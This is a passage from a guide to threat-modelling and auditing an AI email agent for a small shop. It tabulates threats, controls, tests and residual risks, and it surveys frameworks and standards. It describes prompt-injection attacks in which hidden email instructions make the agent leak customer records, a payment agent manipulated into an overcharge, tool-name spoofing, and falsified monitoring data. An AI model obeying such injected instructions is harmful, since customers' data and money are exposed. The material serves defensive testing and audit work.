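Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate the cost of each control from 1 to 4. They give a list of permitted tool calls, which is similar to the recipient rule, a 1 or 2, and multi-factor authentication a 3. Logs and alerts don't lower a path's score, because they limit the damage from an attack without making it harder to carry out.

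### From threats to controls

The team now gives every threat a control, an owner, a test and a statement of the residual risk. The owner should have the authority to change the control and accept the residual risk.

| Threat | Control | Owner | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send out a customer's record | Recipient rule in the program | Lead developer | With the filter off, send messages that ask for other customers' records | The stranger controls the customer's mailbox |
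| The agent confuses two customers | Recipient rule | Lead developer | Write from accounts with identical names | The stored address is wrong |
| Someone posing as a customer has the stored address changed | Read-only database account for the agent | Database administrator | Try to change a record through the agent's account | The impostor persuades an employee instead |
| The agent promises a refund or discount | A person approves replies about money | Head of customer service | Replay old refund requests, some with added pressure | An unusual wording gets past the check, or the reviewer is careless |
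| A reply contains a fraudulent link | The program removes all links except those to the shop's site | Lead developer | Ask the agent to repeat links from an email | A false phone number or bank account in plain text |
| The agent gives dangerous product advice | Approved texts for safety questions | Product manager | Ask about weight limits in many different ways | The agent doesn't recognize a safety question |
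| A flood of mail blocks the service | Limits per sender, a spending cap and a backup queue for staff | Operations manager | Send a day's worth of mail in ten minutes | Many senders at once, or slow replies from staff |
| The model's host leaks customer data | The program sends only the fields a reply needs | Privacy officer | Inspect a random sample of what the program sends | A leak still exposes those fields |
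| A new model or library behaves differently | Fixed versions, with every test repeated before an update | Lead developer | Try to install an unapproved version | A flaw that the tests don't trigger |
| An employee makes a harmful change to the instructions | A second person approves each change | Head of customer service | Try to publish a change alone | Both people miss the problem |
| A stranger obtains the standing instructions | No passwords or other secrets in them | Lead developer | Search the instructions for secrets | The stranger learns the agent's rules |
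| Nobody can establish who requested a cancellation | A log that the agent can't edit | Operations manager | Reconstruct ten random cases from the log | The log can't prove who was using the customer's account |

Some of these controls depend on others. If the agent could edit the database, a stranger could get it to change a customer's stored address and then ask for the record, and the recipient rule would allow the reply. A team that gave the agent broader database access to save time would therefore weaken the recipient rule, even though the two seem unrelated.

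The team runs the first test with the filter off to learn whether the recipient rule works by itself. If the filter caught every test message, the rule could be broken without anyone noticing.

Controls can also create new threats. For example, the log is a data store full of personal information, and it wasn't in the original diagram. The team has to add it, apply the relevant STRIDE categories, and decide who may read it.

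### Events that force a revision

The most obvious reason to revisit the threat model is a change in the agent's permissions. If the shop lets the agent issue refunds, a persuasive customer can get money instead of just a promise, so checking the wording of replies is no longer enough. The threat model would also need revising if the agent were given a memory that lasts from one email to the next, because a stranger's instruction could then affect a reply to someone else weeks later.

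Wider access can make an existing threat more serious. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates an attack that wastes a model's capacity as more severe in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker needs high privileges in the general list but none in that scenario. The shop would face a similar change if it first offered the agent only to registered customers and later opened it to everyone.

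Changes to an agent's instructions are easy to overlook because the program's code stays the same. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) analyzes AP2, a Google protocol that lets agents make payments for users. In one of the paper's attacks, a user asks for a camera for at most $50. A recent update has changed only the prompt of the agent that checks spending limits, so the agent now accepts exceptions that seem justified by the context. A dishonest merchant claims that the purchase may need up to $80. The agent raises no warning, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every digital signature valid.

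In another of their attacks, a competitor connects a tool server to a shared platform and gives one tool almost the same name as the genuine one. The competitor then receives some requests, along with details of live transactions. Adding a tool supplier is therefore a reason to revisit the threat model, even if the agent gains no new abilities.

The shop should also revise the threat model after an incident or a failed test, or when it learns that an assumption was false. For example, if an employee finds an old website feature that still reads the customer database, the shop can no longer assume that only the agent and staff can reach the database.

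### What the agent-specific methods add

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides an agent system into seven layers and ranks threats by likelihood and impact, as *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) explains. One layer covers the systems that monitor the agent. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) notes that monitoring data may be falsified or lost in noise. This threat would be a useful addition to the shop's model, because someone who floods the mailbox might also be trying to hide the traces of another attack.

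*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that analysts can't use STRIDE or OWASP's list to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. This criticism is fair when the analyst only checks one element at a time. It is less persuasive when the analyst also draws an attack tree, as the shop did to trace the stranger's instruction from the mailbox to the reply.

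The best evidence for MAESTRO comes from Aviv and colleagues, who used it to build a catalog of 48 threats to AP2. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that generates STRIDE threats with a language model, once for each of five protocol configurations. It found 19 of the 48 threats in full and 13 in part. Two outside specialists reviewed the other 16 and concluded that all were valid and distinct. The catalog covered all 124 threat scenarios that STRIDE-GPT produced.

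This comparison favors MAESTRO because missed threats were counted against the catalog built with it. It also compared the work of researchers who had studied the protocol closely to the output of an automated tool, so the 16 missed threats may reflect the researchers' extra effort as much as the framework. The researchers did demonstrate attacks covering the eight threats they rated most serious, so at least those are more than theoretical.

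*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Anyone building a threat model by hand can use the extra category as a simple reminder to consider these attacks. The paper also automates the analysis with models that read system diagrams, trained on about 1,200 synthetic examples. Before training, one of the models found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The published evaluation consists mainly of training curves and examples like this one, and it doesn't measure how many threats the system misses.

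STRIDE-AI reinterprets all six original categories. For instance, information disclosure becomes the recovery of a model's training data, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing its safety training. These are real threats, but if the shop replaced the old meanings with the new ones, it would miss its main disclosure risk, an email containing a customer's record, and its main privilege risk, a stranger who acts with the agent's rights.

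Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested the STRIDE-AI framework on a chatbot that answered product questions and read customer emails, much like the shop's agent. They tried 50 attack prompts three times each. After they cleaned up the incoming text and marked where each email began and ended, the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The two defenses helped against those prompts, but the result doesn't show that STRIDE-AI finds more threats than another method, since any analyst who knew about prompt injection could have run the same test. A 15% success rate is also too high for a public mailbox, because a stranger can keep trying.

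Aviv and colleagues considered both ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI for their comparison, but found no public materials that would have let them reproduce either analysis.

**OWASP's agentic threat model** is separate from its better-known top ten for language-model applications. *ATAG* (2025) argues that the top ten doesn't sufficiently cover the risks that build up when agents reason, keep memories and call tools, and that the agentic model has begun to address them. For the shop, a list like this is a good way to prompt more ideas after the team has written down its own threats. None of these studies measured whether analysts find more threats with OWASP's model.

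**Goal-driven attack trees** start with harmful outcomes, as the shop's model does. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) describe each attack by its preconditions, the attacker's actions and the resulting harm, which can reveal causes that attacks share. In their healthcare example, unchecked text from outside sources makes both hidden instructions and a poisoned knowledge base possible, so one control may help against both.

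They score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5. A missed critical illness gets 4 × 5 = 20. They chose the scores themselves and had not yet asked doctors or security specialists to check them. Tuma and colleagues' study gives the general approach some indirect support. It also favored starting with risk, but it didn't involve language models.

### How much work is enough

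The students' hours give a rough idea of how long the work takes. In the first two years, their drawings averaged about 14 elements, close to the 16 in the shop's drawing, and each team spent 25 hours in total, half of it writing up the threats. In the third year, the drawings averaged 47 elements, close to the 46 in the market report system, and the work took 74 hours.

Those teams saved time by treating similar elements as one. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst checking every threat to every element would need up to seven working days for the smallest drawing in the first two years and up to 26 for the largest. A small shop is unlikely to spend a month analyzing threats to an agent that answers product questions.

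An incomplete analysis can still be useful. Before the four teams in the third year used STRIDE, their instructors asked them to specify how the system should verify users' identities. All four assumed that it would, without saying how. After the analysis, they required hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted logins, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. A real product needs these protections, though practice with the system may have contributed to the change, and four teams are too few to prove much.

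Choosing between STRIDE variants probably isn't worth much time. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference in precision or productivity. Building the threat model a second time, independently, looks more valuable. When Adamov and colleagues ran ThreMoLIA on the vulnerable bank with two different sets of background documents, it covered 54 and 52 of the 63 flaws, but the two lists together covered 58. A second attempt may help even more when people build the model, given how widely the student teams' results varied.

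A language model can provide that second list in minutes, but it shouldn't be the only source. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on classifying threats to 5G networks with STRIDE. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modeling. Discovering threats is a different task from classifying them, and newer models may do better at both. A team could therefore try the model first on a system whose flaws the team already knows.

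The shop might have two people each spend a day listing threats separately, then compare their lists with one from a language model. They should spend most of the remaining time on paths that lead to the three unacceptable outcomes and review the rest of the drawing quickly. Each row of the finished table can then become a ticket in the system the developers already use, with the owner's name on it and the test as the condition for closing it.

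## Auditing an agent's threat model

The furniture shop's table gives a control and a test for each of twelve threats, but the people who wrote it also built the agent. An outside auditor can check the table by establishing five things in order, since a mistake at one step undermines the steps after it. For example, perfect test results are useless if the team tested a different system from the one that now answers customers.

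| What the auditor establishes | Evidence to demand | A result that fails the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram matches the running system | A list of models, tools and permissions exported from the live system, and its recent logs | The logs show a tool or data flow that isn't in the diagram |
| The list of threats is complete enough | The team's list and assumptions, and a second list that the auditor made before seeing them | A missing threat leads to an outcome the managers had ruled out |
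| Each control can affect its threat | The control's code or settings, and the point where it acts | The attack can succeed without passing that point |
| The tests simulate that threat | Every test message, with the settings and results of every run | The tests use a different actor, route or harm |
| Someone with authority accepted the residual risk | A dated signature, the results that person saw, and proof of the authority | The signature is older than the results, or the person had no right to accept the risk |

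### One row of the shop's table

In the table's first row, a stranger's hidden instruction makes the agent send out a customer's record. The control is the recipient rule, which lets the program send a record only to the address stored in that record.

In the shop's diagram, the program fetches new mail and looks up customers in the database. Suppose the logs show that it also searches old messages, because a developer added that function to help with follow-up questions. Old messages contain other customers' addresses and complaints, which the recipient rule doesn't protect because it covers only database records. The shop would fail the audit at this point, before anyone had looked at its tests.

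An automatic inventory would make such additions easier to spot. The Agent Control Standard, an open specification for controlling agents while they run, includes a "bill of materials" that changes with the agent. It is meant to show which tools, models and software versions the agent uses and which data they can reach.

Completeness is harder to judge because nobody knows the true number of threats, but two independent lists allow a rough estimate. Suppose the auditor lists 15 threats, including 10 of the 12 on the shop's list. If the auditor also found five sixths of all threats, the total would be 15 ÷ (5/6), or 18. The two lists together contain 17, so about one threat would be missing from both.

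That estimate is usually too low, since two people tend to find the same obvious threats and miss the same obscure ones. The same calculation gives 58 or 59 flaws for the two runs of Adamov and colleagues' tool on the vulnerable bank application, which had 63. The auditor should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, and fail the shop only for a missing threat that leads to one of the three outcomes its managers wouldn't accept.

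Whether the recipient rule works against its threat depends on how the program recognizes a record. If it searches each reply for an exact copy, it will miss a record that the model has paraphrased or translated. A safer design tracks which records the model receives while answering a message and allows the reply to go only to the matching address. The auditor also needs to know whether the rule checks the CC and BCC fields as well as the main recipient, and whether anyone can change a stored address by email.

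The test messages for this row have to arrive by email from outside addresses. If a developer typed 300 jailbreaks straight into the model, the shop would fail this row, because those messages simulate a different actor and route. The tests should also include ordinary customer requests, since a program that never sent anything would pass every attack test.

The residual risk in this row is that the stranger controls the customer's mailbox. The lead developer owns the row and can change the program, but may not have the authority to accept a risk to customers' data on the shop's behalf. The auditor would ask for the document that grants that authority. In a large company, the risk should also appear in a register that senior managers see. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends using such registers to bring risks from individual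 systems to the attention of enterprise leaders.

### Removing a control

A system can pass its tests for reasons unrelated to the control credited with the result. For instance, Maiorano's rate limit stopped attacks that another defense was supposed to catch. The auditor finds out what a control contributes by running the same attacks with and without it.

For the shop, the auditor would make a copy of the agent with invented customers and put a distinctive order number in each record. The auditor then sends 300 messages that ask for other customers' records, and searches all outgoing mail for those numbers. With the odds from the shop's attack tree, the results might look like this:

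| Filter on incoming mail | Recipient rule | Records sent to the wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 120 |
| On | Off | 36 |
| Off | On | 0 |
| On | On | 0 |

The run with both controls off shows that the attacks work. If it had also produced no leaks, the zeros in the other runs would not be evidence that the controls work, because the messages might have been too weak to cause leaks. The rule alone reduces 120 leaks to none, so it works as described in the table, at least against these messages.

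Removing one control at a time from the finished system can make a useful control look useless. If the auditor switches off only the filter, the number of leaks stays at zero. But with the rule off, the filter stopped 84 of the 120 leaks, so it is a worthwhile backup in case the rule breaks. If both controls had been perfect, removing either one would have changed nothing, and only the run without both would have shown that the shop needed at least one of them.

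The auditor should change only the recipient rule between runs. If turning it on also turns on a login or a message limit, the comparison can't separate their effects. A model's behavior also varies from run to run, so a difference between 36 leaks and 40 could be chance, but a fall from 120 to none is too large to be.

Some controls, such as refusal training, are hard to remove because they are part of the model itself. An auditor would need a version of the model without refusal training, which usually only the developer can supply. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state which safeguards were active during a test and give results under other conditions. It cites earlier work on companies that published results only with safeguards on, which can make a model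 look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak.

### What 300 clean tests can establish

Zero leaks in 300 tests doesn't mean the leak rate is zero. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

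Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. For 300 tests, this gives 1%, compared with an exact figure of 0.99%. Thirty clean tests give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

If the true success rate is at the 1% limit, a stranger who sends 200 messages will probably succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that the chance of at least one of 200 messages succeeding is at most 5%, the auditor would need about 11,700 tests with no successful attack.

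The limit also depends on which rate the auditor wants to know. In the run with the rule on and the filter off, the model ignores many of the hidden instructions, so only about 120 of the 300 messages would lead the program to attempt a forbidden reply. The tests therefore put an upper limit of 1% on the chance that a message causes a leak, but an upper limit of 3/120, or 2.5%, on the chance that the rule fails when needed. The program's log shows how often the rule had to act, so the auditor should ask for that count.

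An auditor can test a rule in ordinary software more efficiently by skipping the model and using a script to submit 3,000 varied forbidden replies straight to the program. The auditor can also read the code. Neither method works in the same way for a filter built on a language model, so the auditor has to rely more on tests of the whole system.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the 300 messages are ten rewordings each of 30 basic attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the shop has in effect run 30 tests and the limit is 10%. The messages should also be a random sample from a described population, such as all the attacks that several testers wrote for this agent. A real attacker looks for whatever works and reuses it rather than sampling at random. The limit also applies only to the kind of threat tested, so the shop can't use it to estimate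 how often the agent gives dangerous advice about bunk beds.

The auditor should see every run, including abandoned ones. A system with a true leak rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a leak. If a developer runs 20 separate batches of 300, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is clean, and the developer could show only that one. A single leak in 300 tests raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. After fixing the cause, the developer needs a fresh set of attacks, because repeating the old set would mostly confirm that the known problem is fixed.

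### What existing standards require

Several organizations have published standards or guidance that cover parts of this procedure. Some start with a threat, but others start with a list of controls and leave the user to identify the threats.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the threat actors and assumptions. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this justifies the claim that they meet the stated requirements. The principles concern people who deliberately misuse a model, so the shop would have to adapt them to cover strangers who trick an honest company's agent.

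The last step produces something close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Security Institute published an example safety case for misuse safeguards alongside *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A safety case needs a threat model to specify the danger it rules out, but its writers still choose which dangers to address.

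A report that follows STREAM must explain the threat model behind each test, the uncertainty of the scores, and which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well on it by clearly describing a bad test.

AIUC-1 is closer to an audit that the shop could buy today. The certificate, from a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers AI agents and has more than 50 controls, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Outside testers must check at least every three months whether the agent produces harmful output or uses its tools without authorization, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

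AIUC-1 also requires a "risk taxonomy", to be reviewed every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy*. The taxonomy sorts risks mainly by what goes wrong, such as harmful outputs, invented facts or bad tool calls. A company could complete it without writing down who would attack the agent or how, so it falls short of a threat model. OWASP compared AIUC-1 with its own list of agent risks and found eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. One is runtime containment, or limits on what an agent can do while it runs, such as the shop's recipient rule.

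The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI rather than how a particular agent behaves. To get certified, the company has to assess AI risks in general, but a buyer can't infer from the certificate that anyone tested the agent with hidden instructions.

The Agent Control Standard defines points where outside software can intervene, for example when an agent receives input, calls a tool or stores a memory. At each point, the software can allow, deny or modify the action, according to the standard's announcement. The shop could enforce its recipient rule there, but it would first have to know that it needed one, because the standard doesn't require a threat model or prescribe which controls to use. The standard's founders donated it to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which announced the transfer in September 2026.

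OWASP's maturity framework, published in June 2026, compares how advanced a company's agents are with how well it governs them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes six types of use, from tools that staff adopt without approval to custom agents like the shop's, and four levels of governance. The upper levels include named owners, logs and continuous monitoring, but the magazine's description doesn't mention a written threat model.

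NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a new index of attacks on agents. The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it could help an auditor make the second list of threats. Its use is voluntary.

NIST also plans "control overlays", sets of security controls adapted to particular uses, for single-agent and multi-agent systems. These were still proposals in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (a presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in new federal documents). NIST had posted an outline only for predictive AI. NIST intends the overlays to work alongside an organization's own risk management, so an organization that adopts them would still have to write its own threat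 model.

| Instrument | Threat model | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles | Recommended | The developer's own plan | Required, preferably with outsiders |
| Safety case | Needed for the argument | Those the argument relies on | Those the argument relies on |
| STREAM | Required in the report | Only a statement of which were active | Sets rules for reporting them |
| Agent Control Standard | Not required | Points where a company can enforce its own | Not required |
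| OWASP maturity framework | Not mentioned | General governance measures | Monitoring at the higher levels |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General risk assessment only | Management of AI | Not of a particular agent's behavior |
| AIUC-1 | Risk categories only | More than 50 | At least every three months |
| NIST overlays for agents | Left to the organization | Planned | Not yet defined |

### Who audits, and what they can see

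AIUC-1 has inherited some of SOC 2's weaknesses. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and the Delve allegations have made that arrangement harder to trust.

AIUC has conflicting roles. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's staff also help customers close gaps before testing them, while Schellman itself acts only as an assessor. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. That incentive is real, but it covers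 only insured losses. If the agent gave a customer's new address to a former partner, the shop might never learn of it or file a claim.

Several buyers could reduce these conflicts by choosing an auditor together and sharing the cost. If the seller has to pay, the fee should be the same whether or not the agent passes, and nobody who designed the controls should judge them.

The auditor also needs more access than a document review provides. Removing a control requires a working copy of the agent, the program's code, and permission to attack the copy. If the shop rents its agent from a vendor, it should negotiate these rights before signing the contract, because the vendor has little reason to grant them later. The auditor doesn't need real customer data, and sharing it would create another place it could leak from.

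The test messages can stay private, but a published summary should state the exact agent and model version, the threats tested, the number of attacks and leaks, and the role of the person who accepted the residual risk. A certificate that covers "the agent" without these details is of little use to buyers.

### Audits after a change

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for twelve months, but models change much more often. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so an agent that always ran on the newest version would have changed models twice in half a year. Even with quarterly tests, it could have run for weeks on a model that nobody had tested in that agent. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

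An auditor would do better to choose which checks to repeat based on what has changed. After a model update, the auditor needs to repeat the attack tests and control removal, because the new model may follow more hidden instructions than the old one. The review of the recipient rule's code remains valid as long as the program stays the same. If the agent gets a new tool, the auditor has to start again from the diagram.

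The threat can change even if the agent doesn't. The AI Security Institute notes that outsiders may find new ways around safeguards. When someone publishes a new kind of injection, the shop should add it to its tests without waiting for the next update.

### Cost, secrecy and checklists

A full audit would be too expensive for many small companies. If each row takes an auditor two days, the shop's twelve rows would take 24 days. Computing would add only 60 dollars, assuming five cents for each of 1,200 runs (300 messages in four configurations). The shop could have the auditor check only the three rows that worry it most, which would take six days. It could also follow the advice in OWASP's maturity framework and reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are sufficient. For example, if the agent couldn't look up customers, it wouldn't need a recipient rule, and the auditor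 wouldn't have to check one.

Companies may also fear that an audit will reveal weaknesses to attackers. A control like the recipient rule needs little secrecy, because a stranger who knows about it still can't get around it. Secrecy matters more for a filter's exact patterns or for tests about biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report, showing them to an independent third party, and publishing a statement from that party. Withholding details doesn't remove the legal risk. If the shop writes down a weakness and leaves it unfixed, a customer harmed by it could use the document in court. But part of the reason for requiring a signature is to make the shop explain decisions it made knowingly.

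Preventing the audit from becoming another checklist is harder. A company could download a threat model, fill in its name and tick all five steps, much as it might track who has completed phishing training. Even people who write security guidance worry about its volume. John Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's work on agents, told Infosecurity Magazine that repeated guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on busy teams.

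One protection is to let the auditor choose which rows to test, without warning, and run the tests personally. The organization that issues a certificate could also test its auditors. It could give them a copy of an agent with the recipient rule secretly disabled, then publish how many noticed. An auditor who checks only documents would probably miss the disabled rule.

It is still unknown whether audits of this kind reduce harm, because nobody appears to have compared audited agents with unaudited ones. Better incident records would help. AIUC has suggested to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that such records include the source of the failure, the control that limited the loss and the result of any reassessment. If they also stated whether an auditor had tested that control, researchers could see how often audited controls fail.
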